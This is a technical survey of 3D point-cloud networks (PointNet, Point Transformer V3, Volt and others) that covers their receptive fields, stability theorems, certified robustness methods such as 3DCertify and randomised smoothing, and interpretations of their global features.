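Transformers combine vectors by *attention*. For each point, the network compares a vector computed from that point with one computed from every other point in its group, which gives a set of scores. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to average the group's features. If three points have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/3. If one score rises enough to make that point's weight twice each of the others, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the other two points contribute less even though they haven't changed. Since no weight is exactly zero, a change at one point affects every point in the group, though the effect may be tiny.

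The original Point Transformer used small groups of nearest neighbours, usually 16, and farthest point sampling between levels. Version 2 replaced the sampling with *grid pooling*, which merges all points in the same cell of a grid. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Point Transformer V3* that 28% of version 2's running time still went on finding neighbours and 26% on encoding their relative positions. Version 3 drops both steps and instead sorts the points along a *space-filling curve*, a path that winds through every cell of a grid so that cells close together on the path are usually close in space. It then cuts the sorted list into patches of 1,024 points and applies attention within each patch.

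Two points a centimetre apart can lie far apart on the curve and end up in different patches. *Reducing the Gap Between Spatial and Space-Filling Curve Neighbors* (2026) proposes a way to compensate for this. Version 3 uses four different curves and shuffles their order, so a point shares its patch with different points from layer to layer. A small convolution before each attention layer also connects points that are close in space. On ScanNet, a benchmark of scanned indoor rooms, one curve gave 74.3% mIoU and four shuffled curves gave 77.3%. Larger patches also helped, up to a point. The score was 75.0% with patches of 16 points, 77.3% with 1,024 and 77.1% with 4,096.

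Sorting lets a single added point affect distant patches in a way that none of the earlier designs does. If the new point lands at position 500 in the list, the point that was at position 1,024 moves into the next patch, the last point of that patch moves into the one after, and so on to the end of the list. The effect on each patch is probably small, but it doesn't fade with distance.

### The leading designs in 2026

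The best recent scores on these two benchmarks come from large transformers with much extra training data. *Utonia* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a modified Point Transformer V3 on 250,000 unlabelled scans of many kinds and a million CAD models, then tuned it on each benchmark. *Volume Transformer* (Yilmaz, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) instead removed most of the components designed for 3D data. Its network, Volt, divides a room into cubes ten centimetres wide, turns each occupied cube into one vector, called a token, and computes attention between every pair of tokens in every layer. *VINO* (Kruse, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) then pretrained Volt without labels on about 90,000 indoor scenes.

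| Network | S3DIS Area 5 (mIoU) | ScanNet validation (mIoU) | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Transformer V3 | 73.4% | 77.5% | The benchmark alone |
| Volt, larger version | – | 80.5% | Several labelled indoor datasets |
| Utonia | 78.1% | 81.1% | Pretraining on scenes and objects |
| VINO | – | 81.8% | Pretraining on indoor scenes |

Small differences in S3DIS scores don't mean much. *Heterogeneous and Adept Snapshot Distillation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls Point Transformer V3's S3DIS result "not stable" and reports the best of several training runs. Networks other than huge pretrained transformers can also score highly. *Channel-Level Relation to Attentive Aggregation with Neighborhood-Homogeneity Constraint for Point Cloud Analysis* (2026) reaches 77.5% on Area 5 by changing how an existing network, DeLA, combines the points in a neighbourhood.

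The scores also depended on training and data, so attention across the whole room does not explain them by itself. On ScanNet200, which has the same rooms as ScanNet but 200 classes, Volt scored 31.0% with little data and ordinary training, while Point Transformer V3, which is built around local groups, scored 35.2%. Volt took a narrow lead, 36.2% to 35.8%, only after Yilmaz and colleagues gave both networks stronger augmentation and regularisation and a convolutional network as teacher. More data and larger models widened the lead to 40.0% against 37.5%.

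None of the four networks in the table pools a scene into one vector and attaches it to every point. VINO comes closest, because it adds 16 *registers*, extra tokens that have no position in the scene but take part in attention with all the others. Kruse and colleagues added them to remove tokens with abnormally large values. Information can pass from one end of a room to the other through a register, but each token draws on the registers with its own weights. When Kruse and colleagues let the part of the network that predicts hidden regions during pretraining use the registers directly, the score fell from 35.9% to 35.3%. This is weak evidence that the registers don't hold a useful summary of the room.

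The segmentation networks do not use a global vector, although their encoders' output could be pooled into one. *PointNDF* (2026), a network that removes noise from point clouds, max-pools the output of a Point Transformer V3 encoder into a single vector for each patch of the cloud.

### One vector or wide context

A global vector and a wide receptive field both let distant points affect a label. To make a global vector, the network compresses the whole point cloud into a fixed number of channels, then gives every point the same copy. A wide receptive field built up over layers gives each point different context, so a point on a chair and a point on the ceiling can receive information from different parts of the room. Öngün and Temizel could test the effect of the global vector in their part-labelling network by removing it, but the same test isn't possible on Volt, which has no global vector.

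Papers use "receptive field" in different senses, which can hide the difference between what one layer covers and what the whole network covers. When Wu and colleagues write that Point Transformer V3 widens the receptive field from 16 to 1,024 points, they mean a single attention layer, and the whole network covers far more. Indoor versions usually start with cells two centimetres wide, and four rounds of grid pooling each double the width, to 32 centimetres. In Volt, a typical scene has about 5,000 occupied ten-centimetre cubes. Because scanned points lie on surfaces, the number of occupied cells should fall roughly with the square of their width, to about 500 at 32 centimetres. One patch holds 1,024 points, so at the network's deepest level, "local" attention probably covers the whole room at once.

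One indirect way a stray point can affect PointNet is by stretching the room-relative positions of the other points. Volt avoids this because its attention depends on the offsets between tokens in fixed units. When Yilmaz and colleagues tried rescaling each scene to the range from 0 to 1, Volt's score on ScanNet200 fell from 36.2% to 35.7%.

The table below lists the routes by which a change at one point can affect other points' labels. How much it affects them depends on the trained weights and on how close those labels were to flipping.

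| Network | Neighbourhood membership | Sampling | Pooling or attention | Return to all points | Farthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ (parts) | The point enters or leaves nearby balls | Centres can change elsewhere too | Maximum in each ball, then over the object | Average of three centres; copies of the global vector | Whole object, through one vector |
| PointNet++ (scenes) | As above | As above | Maximum in each ball, up to 16 large regions | Average of three centres at each level | Much of the box, through overlapping regions |
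| DGCNN | Neighbours can change at any distance | None | Maximum over neighbours, then over all points | Not needed | Whole input, through one vector and distant neighbours |
| ResGCN-28 | As in DGCNN, with wider spacing | None | As in DGCNN, over 28 layers | Not needed | Whole input, as in DGCNN |
| RandLA-Net | The 16 nearest points can change | Random, so positions have no effect | Weighted sum over neighbours | Copy from the nearest surviving point | A region that widens with each level |
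| KPConv | The point enters or leaves nearby balls | Only the point's own grid cells change | Sum weighted by position | Copy from the nearest surviving point | A region that widens with each level |
| Point Transformer V1, V2 | The nearest points can change | V1: centres can change elsewhere; V2: only the point's own cells | Attention over small groups | V1: average of nearby centres; V2: copy from the cell | A region that widens with each level |
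| Point Transformer V3 | An added or deleted point shifts all later patches | Only the point's own grid cells change | Attention over up to 1,024 points | Copy from the cell | Whole scene, through sorting and the deepest levels |
| Volt | Every token is a neighbour of every other | Fixed cubes; only the point's own cubes change | Attention over all tokens | Each token supplies its own cube | Whole scene in one layer, with no single vector |

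## What can be proved about stability

The damage done through these routes depends on the trained weights, but some limits hold for PointNet whatever its weights, because max pooling is so simple. These limits mostly concern the global vector, but guaranteeing the labels usually requires computing a separate proof for each trained network and each point cloud.

### Which functions PointNet can represent

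Qi and colleagues proved two theorems about PointNet. Their first theorem concerns the functions that such a network can compute. Suppose f assigns a number to every cloud S of n points in a unit cube, and suppose f is continuous, so that similar clouds get similar numbers. "Similar" here means a small Hausdorff distance, measured in both directions and without squaring. Then for any tolerance ε there are a continuous per-point function h and a continuous function γ such that

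|f(S) − γ(max h(xᵢ))| < ε

for every such cloud, provided that h has enough channels. As before, the maximum is separate for each channel.

The proof cuts the cube into small cells and gives each cell its own channel, which reaches its highest value when a point lies in that cell. Max pooling then yields a list of the occupied cells. This list describes the cloud to within the size of a cell, and γ computes f from it. With ten cells along each side, the construction needs 1,000 channels, about as many as PointNet has. According to Qi and colleagues, trained networks find a more efficient solution.

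The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, and a continuous function can still change sharply when its input changes slightly. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that depend on point density. One such function is the average position, which is 0.34 for the cloud {0, 0.01, 1} and 0.66 for {0, 0.99, 1}, although the two clouds are only 0.01 apart in Hausdorff distance. This may not matter for recognising shapes, since a scanner records more points on nearby surfaces whatever the object is.

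### Critical points and the upper-bound shape

The stability theorem describes changes that leave PointNet's pooled vector exactly as it was. Write u(S) for the pooled vector of a cloud S, K for its number of channels, and f(S) = γ(u(S)) for the network's output. For every S there are two sets, a *critical point set* C and an *upper-bound shape* N, such that

f(T) = f(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ N,

and C has at most K points. In words, the output stays the same if the new cloud T keeps all the critical points and adds nothing outside the upper-bound shape.

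To prove this, let C contain, for each channel, one point of S that supplies the maximum. C has at most K points, and fewer if the same point is chosen for several channels. Let N contain every position x at which h(x) does not exceed u(S) in any channel. No channel's maximum can fall if T contains C, and none can rise if T lies inside N. When both conditions hold, the pooled vector is unchanged, and so is everything the network computes from it.

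In the three-point example, with points at 0, 1.4 and 3 and h(x) = (x, 3 − x), the pooled vector is (3, 3). The critical points are 0 and 3, and the upper-bound shape is the interval from 0 to 3. Deleting the middle point or adding a thousand points between 0 and 3 leaves the pooled vector unchanged. Adding a point at 7, outside the interval, raises the first channel to 7. For a real network, Qi and colleagues found the upper-bound shape by applying h to points throughout a surrounding cube and keeping those that did not exceed the pooled vector in any channel.

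A typical ModelNet40 object has 1,024 points and PointNet has 1,024 channels, so the limit of K critical points still allows every point to be critical. The limit is more useful for scenes. The released scene code max-pools 4,096 points in 1,024 channels, so at least 3,072 points in each block are not critical.

The theorem also assumes that h depends on a single point, but in the published network it also depends on two alignment matrices, each computed from its own max-pooled vector of 1,024 channels. The output is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if a disturbance preserves the maxima in all three pooling steps, and these maxima may come from as many as 3,072 points.

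### What the theorem leaves open

Qi and colleagues use critical points to explain why PointNet loses little accuracy when half of an object's points are missing, but this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 100 of 1,024 points are critical and half of the points are removed at random. The chance that all 100 critical points survive is below one in 10³⁰, so some of the maxima almost certainly fall and the theorem no longer applies. PointNet probably stays accurate because the maxima fall only slightly, since nearby points have almost the same values, or because the difference has little effect on the output of the later layers.

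The theorem also gives no bound on the damage when a critical point moves or disappears, or when a new point lands outside the upper-bound shape. An attacker can target any of these cases.

In segmentation, a point's label also depends on the direct path. If the pooled vector is unchanged, a point that hasn't moved keeps its label (again assuming no alignment matrices). If a point moves within the upper-bound shape, its label can still change, as the middle point's does in the example when it moves from 1.4 to 1.6. Qi and colleagues report that labels stay consistent for clouds between the critical set and the upper-bound shape, but they support this with pictures of sample objects, not a proof.

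### When points move

A different bound covers small movements of any points, critical or not. It requires h to be *L-Lipschitz*, which means that moving a point by a distance d changes each channel of h by at most Ld. Suppose that every point of S moves by at most d, giving S′. In some channel, let x be the point that supplied the maximum and x′ its new position. Then

u(S′) ≥ h(x′) ≥ h(x) − Ld = u(S) − Ld,

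so the maximum falls by at most Ld. Exchanging S and S′ shows that it rises by at most Ld. The number of points doesn't appear in the bound, so moving one point can do as much harm to a given channel as moving all of them.

Averaging dilutes the effect of a single point. If one point among n moves by d, the average changes by at most Ld/n. If all the points move by d, the average can change by as much as Ld, and its advantage over a maximum disappears. This worst case requires every movement to push the channel the same way. Random jitter partly cancels in an average, whereas a maximum tends to pick out the points whose values the jitter has raised.

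The same reasoning gives limits for added and deleted points.

| Disturbance | Largest change in a max-pooled channel | Largest change in an averaged channel |
|---|---|---|
| One of n points moves by d | Ld | Ld/n |
| All n points move by d | Ld | Ld |
| One point appears | L × distance to the nearest original point | L × average distance to the original points / (n + 1) |
| One point disappears | L × distance to the nearest remaining point | L × average distance to the remaining points / n |

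In the three-point example, L is 1. A stray point at 7 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, and it raises the first max-pooled channel by exactly 4. That channel's average rises by 1.38, from 1.47 to 2.85. With 1,024 original points spread over the same interval, the average would rise by only about 0.005, but the maximum would still rise by 4.

Averaging does worse than max pooling when many extra points appear in one place. Adding three more points at 3 does not change the maximum but raises the average from 1.47 to 2.23. Max pooling therefore suits scans whose density varies, while averaging is better for those with a few outliers.

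Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions*, prove general versions of these bounds for clouds of any size. Max pooling is Lipschitz with respect to Hausdorff distance, and averaging is Lipschitz with respect to *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one cloud into the other. Neither operation is Lipschitz with respect to the other's distance. When the whole pooled vector is measured by its Euclidean length, the Lipschitz constant for max pooling is the square root of the number of channels, which is 32 for PointNet's 1,024 channels.

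They also compared max pooling with averaging on small networks with one layer before pooling. To each ModelNet40 test object they added a single point, the one farthest from the origin in the whole collection. Accuracy fell by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and by 2.0 with averaging. In another test, on film reviews represented as sets of word vectors, they added noise to every element of the input. Accuracy fell by 13.6 points with averaging and by 4.8 with max pooling. The noise was always positive, between 0 and 0.2 in each coordinate, so it shifted everything in one direction and could not cancel out. Averaging should lose less accuracy under sensor jitter that is equally likely to go either way.

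The weak point of all these bounds is L, which is impractical to compute exactly even for a two-layer network. Researchers usually replace it with an upper bound, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. If each of five layers can stretch a vector by a factor of three, the product is 243, so the bound allows a movement of 0.01 to change a channel by up to 2.43, which is too much to guarantee any label. On ModelNet40, the bounds that Nikolentzos and Skianis computed for whole networks were close to the actual changes for averaging but very loose for max pooling.

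Stability is even harder to prove for attention. Nikolentzos and Skianis show that pooling with learned attention weights need not be Lipschitz with respect to either distance, and they cite an earlier proof that standard self-attention, the kind transformers use, isn't Lipschitz. A Lipschitz constant does exist for a fixed number of points in a bounded region, but it may be too large to be useful.

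### From a bound to a certificate

A *certificate* is a proof that no disturbance within a stated range changes the output for a given input. The three-point network is small enough to certify by hand. It labels a point "upper" if x exceeds G/2, where G is the first pooled channel. If an attacker can move every point by up to d, then x changes by at most d and G/2 by at most d/2, so the difference changes by at most 1.5d. The middle point starts 0.1 below the threshold, so its label cannot change if d is less than 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067. If only the other two points can move, the limit rises to 0.2, because the middle point's x is fixed and only G/2 can change.

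The point at 3 starts 1.5 above the threshold, so the same calculation certifies its label for any d below 1, but the label actually holds until d reaches about 1.53. The certified limit is lower because the calculation allows x to fall by d while G rises by d, which can't happen here because this point supplies G. Certificates for real networks have the same weakness on a larger scale. They can fail to certify a label that no attack could change, although they never certify one that an attack could change.

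### 3DCertify and the pooling layer

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first program to certify PointNet against rotations and similar transformations. The program first finds limits on where each point can move. Under a rotation by an angle θ about the vertical axis, a point's first coordinate becomes x cos θ − y sin θ. For small angles this is close to the straight line x − yθ, and the program adds proven limits on the error. For a point at (1, 1, 1) and angles of up to 90 degrees either way, those limits are −2.47 and 1.23, too wide to be useful because the object itself is about that size. For angles of up to one degree either way, the error is below 0.0002. Lorenz and colleagues therefore cut a wide range of angles into slices, usually of two degrees, and certify each one separately.

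The program then carries these limits through the network one layer at a time. For each value inside the network, it computes an upper and a lower limit that are linear functions of earlier values. If the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, the program has proved that the label can't change.

Max pooling is the hard step, since it combines so many points at once. Take two inputs, a between −1 and 0.25 and b between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, an existing verifier on which 3DCertify builds, uses the limits

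b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 1.

The upper limit is a constant, so the verifier no longer knows that the maximum is small when b is small. 3DCertify uses

b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75b,

which gives 0.25 instead of 1 when b is 0. Finding such a limit becomes exponentially harder as the number of inputs grows, so 3DCertify pools groups of up to ten values and then pools the results.

Lorenz and colleagues measured the gain by certifying ModelNet40 classifiers against rotations of up to 3 degrees, without slicing. They used 100 test objects and counted only those the network already classified correctly.

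| Points per object | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified with DeepPoly's pooling limit | 95.1% | 91.3% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Certified with 3DCertify's pooling limit | 97.5% | 93.5% | 66.7% | 37.1% |

The largest gain is 15.6 percentage points, at 256 points. The limits become looser as the pooling layer grows, so the decline along each row doesn't show that PointNet becomes less stable with more points.

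The paper's best-known result certifies 95.7% of objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. It applies to classification with 64 points, rotation about the vertical axis only, and a network trained on objects rotated about that axis. For rotations about all three axes, the certified share was 58.7% at 5 degrees.

### Certified part labels

Lorenz and colleagues also certified a part-segmentation version of PointNet on ShapeNet objects. Its shared layers have 64, 128, 256 and 128 outputs. The network max-pools the fourth layer's output into a global vector of 128 channels and joins a copy to each point's features from the first three layers, giving 576 channels per point. DeepPoly couldn't handle this join because the joined layer draws on several earlier layers instead of one, so Lorenz and colleagues added rules for copying and joining vectors.

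With 64 points per object, 3DCertify proved that about 96.5% of the correctly labelled points keep their labels under any rotation of up to 5 degrees about the vertical axis, and about 95.6% under any rotation of up to 10 degrees. With 1,024 points, the share was 95.5% at 5 degrees. When Lorenz and colleagues gave each coordinate a separate range, ignoring that all the points turn by the same angle, they could certify only 44.1% at 5 degrees.

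These figures are direct evidence that a network joining local and global features can be stable. However, a rotation moves all the points together and leaves the shape intact. The segmentation results don't cover a few misplaced points, added points or points that move independently, which are the disturbances most likely to show whether the global vector spreads damage. The certified network also lacks one of PointNet's shared paths, the alignment matrices, because verifiers of this kind can't compute useful limits for them efficiently.

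For classification, Lorenz and colleagues certified robustness to independent point movements, where every coordinate of every point could shift by up to 0.01, or about 1% of the object's size. They compared ordinary training; adversarial training, which uses attacked examples generated during training; and provable training, which reduces a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The figures are for point clouds of 64 points.

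| Pooling | Training | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | Adversarial | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Maximum | Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% | 0.0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 47.7% |
| Average | Provable | 72.7% | 85.3% |

After adversarial training, networks with average pooling appear twice as robust as those with max pooling. But DeepPoly can represent an average exactly and a maximum only approximately, so part of the difference may come from the proof method rather than the networks. After provable training, which shapes a network to suit the proof, max pooling appears more robust. Provable training also works for larger clouds, where a max-pooling network with 2,048 points reached 94.9% certified robustness and 77.4% accuracy. The choice of training thus mattered far more than the choice of pooling, but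 provable training lowered accuracy by about eight or nine percentage points on 64-point clouds.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a faster way to limit the maximum. Their program, MaxLin, looks for the input with the highest upper limit, uᵢ, and the second-highest upper limit, uⱼ. Unless input i is certain to be the largest, MaxLin uses

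maximum ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ is the lower limit of that input. For the inputs a and b above, this gives 0.25 + 0.75b, the same line as 3DCertify, but without a search and without splitting the points into groups. On ordinarily trained PointNet classifiers with 64 points and shifts of up to 0.005, MaxLin certified 47.67% of objects against 40.70% for 3DCertify, in 37 seconds per object instead of 96. At 256 points both certified only 4.49%. The point-cloud results of Xiao and colleagues are for classification only.

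### Certificates by voting

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the input can't change the result, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap heavily. The guarantee applies to the most common label, not to the network's answer on a single input.

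Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this to segmentation. A cloud with 2,048 points has 2,048 votes, and a few points near boundaries will always be unstable. Fischer and colleagues let the method abstain on those points. It gives a label only if that label's probability under noise exceeds a threshold τ. All the labels that it gives then stay the same for any movement of the cloud whose total L2 length is at most

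R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method can only estimate probabilities from samples, so it corrects for making thousands of estimates at once. This keeps the chance of any false guarantee in a cloud to at most 0.1%.

They tested it on 100 ShapeNet objects, each scaled so that its farthest point was at distance 1 from the centre. An ordinary network labelled about 90% of the points correctly. The table gives the share of points whose labels were both correct and certified at σ = 0.25.

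| Threshold τ | Radius R | Coordinates only | Coordinates and surface normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 62% | 78% |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 52% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 41% | 62% |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 20% | 39% |

The method gave no label to most of the other points. At the lowest threshold, it abstained on 32% of points when the input had no normals and 16% when it included them.

A radius of 0.17 covers one point moving by 0.17, or all 2,048 points moving by 0.0037 each. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.05, the radius covers changes to 11 points, since moving t points by 0.05 each gives a Euclidean norm of 0.05√t. In the results with normals, the noise altered only the positions, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who changes the normals too. Assuming that the normals stay fixed is generous, because software processing a real scan would estimate them from the altered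 points.

The certified network appears to be hierarchical, since Fischer and colleagues call it "PointNetV2" and cite PointNet++. They also average three runs because the network involves randomness, which fits PointNet++'s random choice of a first centre. Smoothing uses only the network's output labels, so it can handle such a network, but the certificate can't show whether the global feature helped. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves a point by 0.4 on average, far enough to carry it from one part of an object to another. Fischer and colleagues attribute many of the fluctuating labels to this movement, which suggests that much of the abstention comes from the direct path.

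They also applied the method to rotations about all three axes, adding noise to the angles. With a certified radius of 0.085 radians (about 5 degrees), 69% of the points had correct certified labels, compared with 77% labelled correctly by the same network without smoothing.

Gaussian smoothing covers only points that move. PointGuard also covers added and deleted points by voting over small random samples of the cloud, as *PointCert* (2023) explains. A sample with no altered points gives the same vote as before. If an attacker replaces 10 of 1,024 points and each sample contains 16, about 85% of the samples contain none of the ten. If "chair" had 80% of the votes, it therefore keeps at least about 65% and still wins. *PointCert* gives deterministic guarantees, which don't depend on a sampling estimate. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025)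 also uses voting, but splits each cloud into overlapping bands of spatial frequency, from broad shape to fine detail. It certifies the majority label against movements of limited L2 length.

All three methods certify the label of a whole object. Voting over small samples would be harder to use for segmentation because a given point appears in only 16 of every 1,024 samples, and most of its neighbours are missing when it does. If the attacker has moved that point, the change affects every sample that contains it.

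## What the global features represent

The stability proofs hold regardless of what the pooled vector encodes, but what it encodes affects which disturbances do harm. A stray point in an empty region can alter a vector that encodes which parts of space contain points, but it should have little effect on one that encodes only that the object is a chair. Researchers have interpreted PointNet's global vector in both ways. They have also interpreted it as a sparse sketch of the shape and, in scenes, as a description of each point's surroundings.

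### Skeletons and occupied regions

The interpretation of the global feature as a sketch comes from plots that Qi and colleagues made of several objects' critical points, the points that supply the channel maxima. They concluded that these points trace each object's skeleton. Points sampled from a CAD model all lie on its surface, so "skeleton" here means a sparse outline, not lines through the middle of the legs and arms. They made the same plots for a teapot, a rabbit, a hand and a human body, none of which was in the datasets. The upper-bound shapes of these objects had more flat surfaces than they should, which Qi and colleagues attribute to training on man-made objects. PointNet apparently represents unfamiliar shapes with the functions it learned from those objects.

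Critical points outline an object less regularly than they appear to in the pictures. According to *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024), they mark the object's prominent regions, but elsewhere their selection looks nearly random, and finer sampling makes the pattern less smooth. On a flat table top, many points probably have almost the same value in a channel, so a tiny difference decides which one is the maximum. Training also affects which points are critical. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Multi-View Rendering for 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (2022), one pretraining method sometimes left only sparse critical points, and another tended to miss thin parts.

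The view that global features encode which parts of space are occupied starts from the approximation proof, in which each channel detects whether a small cell of space contains a point. To see what trained channels detect, Qi and colleagues picked 15 of PointNet's 1,024 channels at random and marked every position in a surrounding cube where the channel's value exceeded 0.5. Each channel responded to its own region, and the regions varied in shape and were scattered through the cube. A trained PointNet therefore seems to encode occupancy as in the proof, but with irregular regions instead of regular cells.

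This could also explain the skeletons. In the three-point example, the two channels respond most strongly at opposite ends of the line, so the critical points are the end points. If a thousand channels respond to regions all around a chair, the critical points will tend to lie on its extremities, and a drawing of them will look like an outline even if PointNet has learned nothing about skeletons.

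### Category and context

Qi and colleagues describe PointNet's segmentation network as relying on "local geometry and global semantics". Their evidence that the global features are semantic is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones end up close together. The global vectors of the ModelNet40 test objects formed clusters by category.

The plotted vectors came from a classifier trained to separate the categories, not from the segmentation network. Vectors that encoded only which regions of space a shape occupies would also form clusters, because upright chairs fill much the same regions. When the segmentation network labels parts, it also receives the category as a separate input, so encoding the category in its pooled vector is less useful.

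A network can recognise an object's category from very few points. Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018), in *Learning to Sample*, trained a network to choose the most useful points for PointNet. With only eight points per object in both training and testing, PointNet reached 83.6% accuracy on ModelNet40, against 61.6% with farthest point sampling and 45.8% with random points. Eight points show little of an object's shape, but the sampling network received all 1,024 points, so it could have encoded the category in the positions it chose.

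For scenes, the evidence that the vector encodes context is indirect. Accuracy rose when Engelmann and colleagues let the pooled vectors of neighbouring blocks exchange information, so the vectors must contain something useful about the surroundings. The gain doesn't show whether they encode the presence of a desk or only of a flat surface at 70 centimetres.

### Critical points and salient points

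Drawing critical points shows which points set the vector, but not which ones affect the answer. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, looked for the points whose removal would do the most harm to a classifier. Deleting a point is all or nothing and has no gradient, so they considered moving it gradually towards the centre of the object instead. Each point's saliency score is

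s = −r² · ∂J/∂r,

where r is its distance from the centre and J is the loss. A positive score means that moving the point inwards raises the loss, so the point supports the correct label. To check the substitution, they deleted 100 of 1,024 points in one copy of an object and moved the same points to the centre in another. PointNet gave both copies the same label in more than 95% of cases.

They then deleted 200 of the 1,024 points from each ModelNet40 object, choosing them in different ways.

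| Points deleted | PointNet's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 random points | 87.7% |
| 200 points that supply the most channel maxima | 58.1% |
| 200 points with the highest saliency scores | 44.3% |

Critical points matter more than average, but the number of maxima a point supplies is a poorer guide to its importance than the gradient. In a PointNet without alignment matrices, a small movement of a non-critical point doesn't change the pooled vector, so the point's saliency is zero. A critical point can also have zero saliency, because the maximum it supplies may have no influence on the decision.

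One reason is that when a point is deleted, another can supply nearly the same maximum. Suppose the three largest values in a channel are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.40. Deleting the first point lowers the maximum by only 0.01, but deleting the first two lowers it by 0.50. The first two points matter together, but a count of maxima and a gradient both assign all the importance to the first. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues recalculated the scores after every few deletions. They also recounted the maxima as they deleted critical points, which did more damage than deleting them all at once.

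The later layers may also give a channel little weight, just as the labelling rule in the three-point example ignores the second channel. Or the channel may count towards a wrong label. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the points with the lowest scores, accuracy rose to 91.4%. This method can't improve a classifier in practice, because computing the loss requires the correct label.

*InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises both methods. Critical points do not take into account the classifier that follows the pooling. It found that saliency maps highlight similar clusters of points in corners even for very different networks, so part of the pattern must come from the method. The factor r² probably contributes, since it enlarges the scores of distant points. The centre is also not a neutral place to move points to, because PointNet classifies a cloud with all 1,024 points at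 the origin as a guitar with 99.2% certainty.

Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, move unwanted points onto a point that remains instead of to the centre. A duplicate can't raise any maximum, so with max pooling this is equivalent to deletion. Moving the points of an aeroplane's wings onto its tail gave the same scores for all 16 classes as moving them onto its fuselage.

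They used this method to remove one part at a time from eight aeroplanes. The wings had the most influence for the four planes with two engines, and the fuselage had the most for the four with four engines. Their explanation is that the extra engines remain when the wings are removed and still indicate the plane's overall shape. This fits the occupancy interpretation well, since an engine can fill part of the same region as a wing.

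Deleting points can also change what the object is. The points that Zheng and colleagues deleted often formed whole parts, such as the base of a lamp, and people also mistook some of the remaining clouds for other objects. Some of the fall to 44.3% may therefore reflect a real change of shape rather than a weakness of PointNet.

### Six kinds of sensitivity

*Interpreting Representation Quality of DNNs for 3D Point Cloud Processing* (Shen, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compares networks by measuring the influence of regions instead of single points. It divides each object into 32 regions and calculates a Shapley value for each one. This measure from game theory is the average change in the score of the correct category when the region joins a random selection of the others. A region's sensitivity is the range over which its Shapley value varies when the object is altered in many ways, divided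 by the total size of all the regions' values.

Three of the alterations affect the whole object: rotation by up to 45 degrees about each axis, translation by up to 0.5 along each axis, and scaling to between half and twice the size. The other three change the local structure within regions. For these, let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the variances of a region's points along its three main directions, from largest to smallest. Then

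edge-like = (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁, surface-like = (λ₂ − λ₃)/λ₁, mass-like = λ₃/λ₁.

A thin rod with variances of 10, 1 and 1 scores 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Shen and colleagues raised and lowered these scores by moving each point at most 0.03.

The study tested six classifiers: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointConv, GCNN, and a GCNN trained adversarially against rotations and translations. PointConv computes its filter weights from the relative positions of neighbours. GCNN is a version of DGCNN that doesn't search for new neighbours at each layer. The table gives the classifiers' average sensitivities on ModelNet10, a ten-category dataset.

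| Network | Rotation | Translation | Scale | Edge-like | Surface-like | Mass-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| PointNet++ | 0.171 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| PointConv | 0.145 | 0.0002 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| DGCNN | 0.174 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| GCNN | 0.174 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
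| GCNN, adversarial training | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

With 32 regions, the average region accounts for about 0.031 of the total influence. PointNet's rotation figure of 0.159 means that a typical region's influence varies over a range about five times its average. The regions most sensitive to rotation usually lay on edges and corners and tended to have the most influence on the answer.

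Shen and colleagues conclude that rotation is the main weakness of these networks, but the comparison between columns isn't quite fair, because a 45-degree rotation moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.77, about 25 times the limit for the structural changes. Comparisons within a column are safer. PointNet is the most sensitive to translation, as expected of a network that uses absolute positions. PointNet++ and PointConv use relative positions, and translation hardly affects them.

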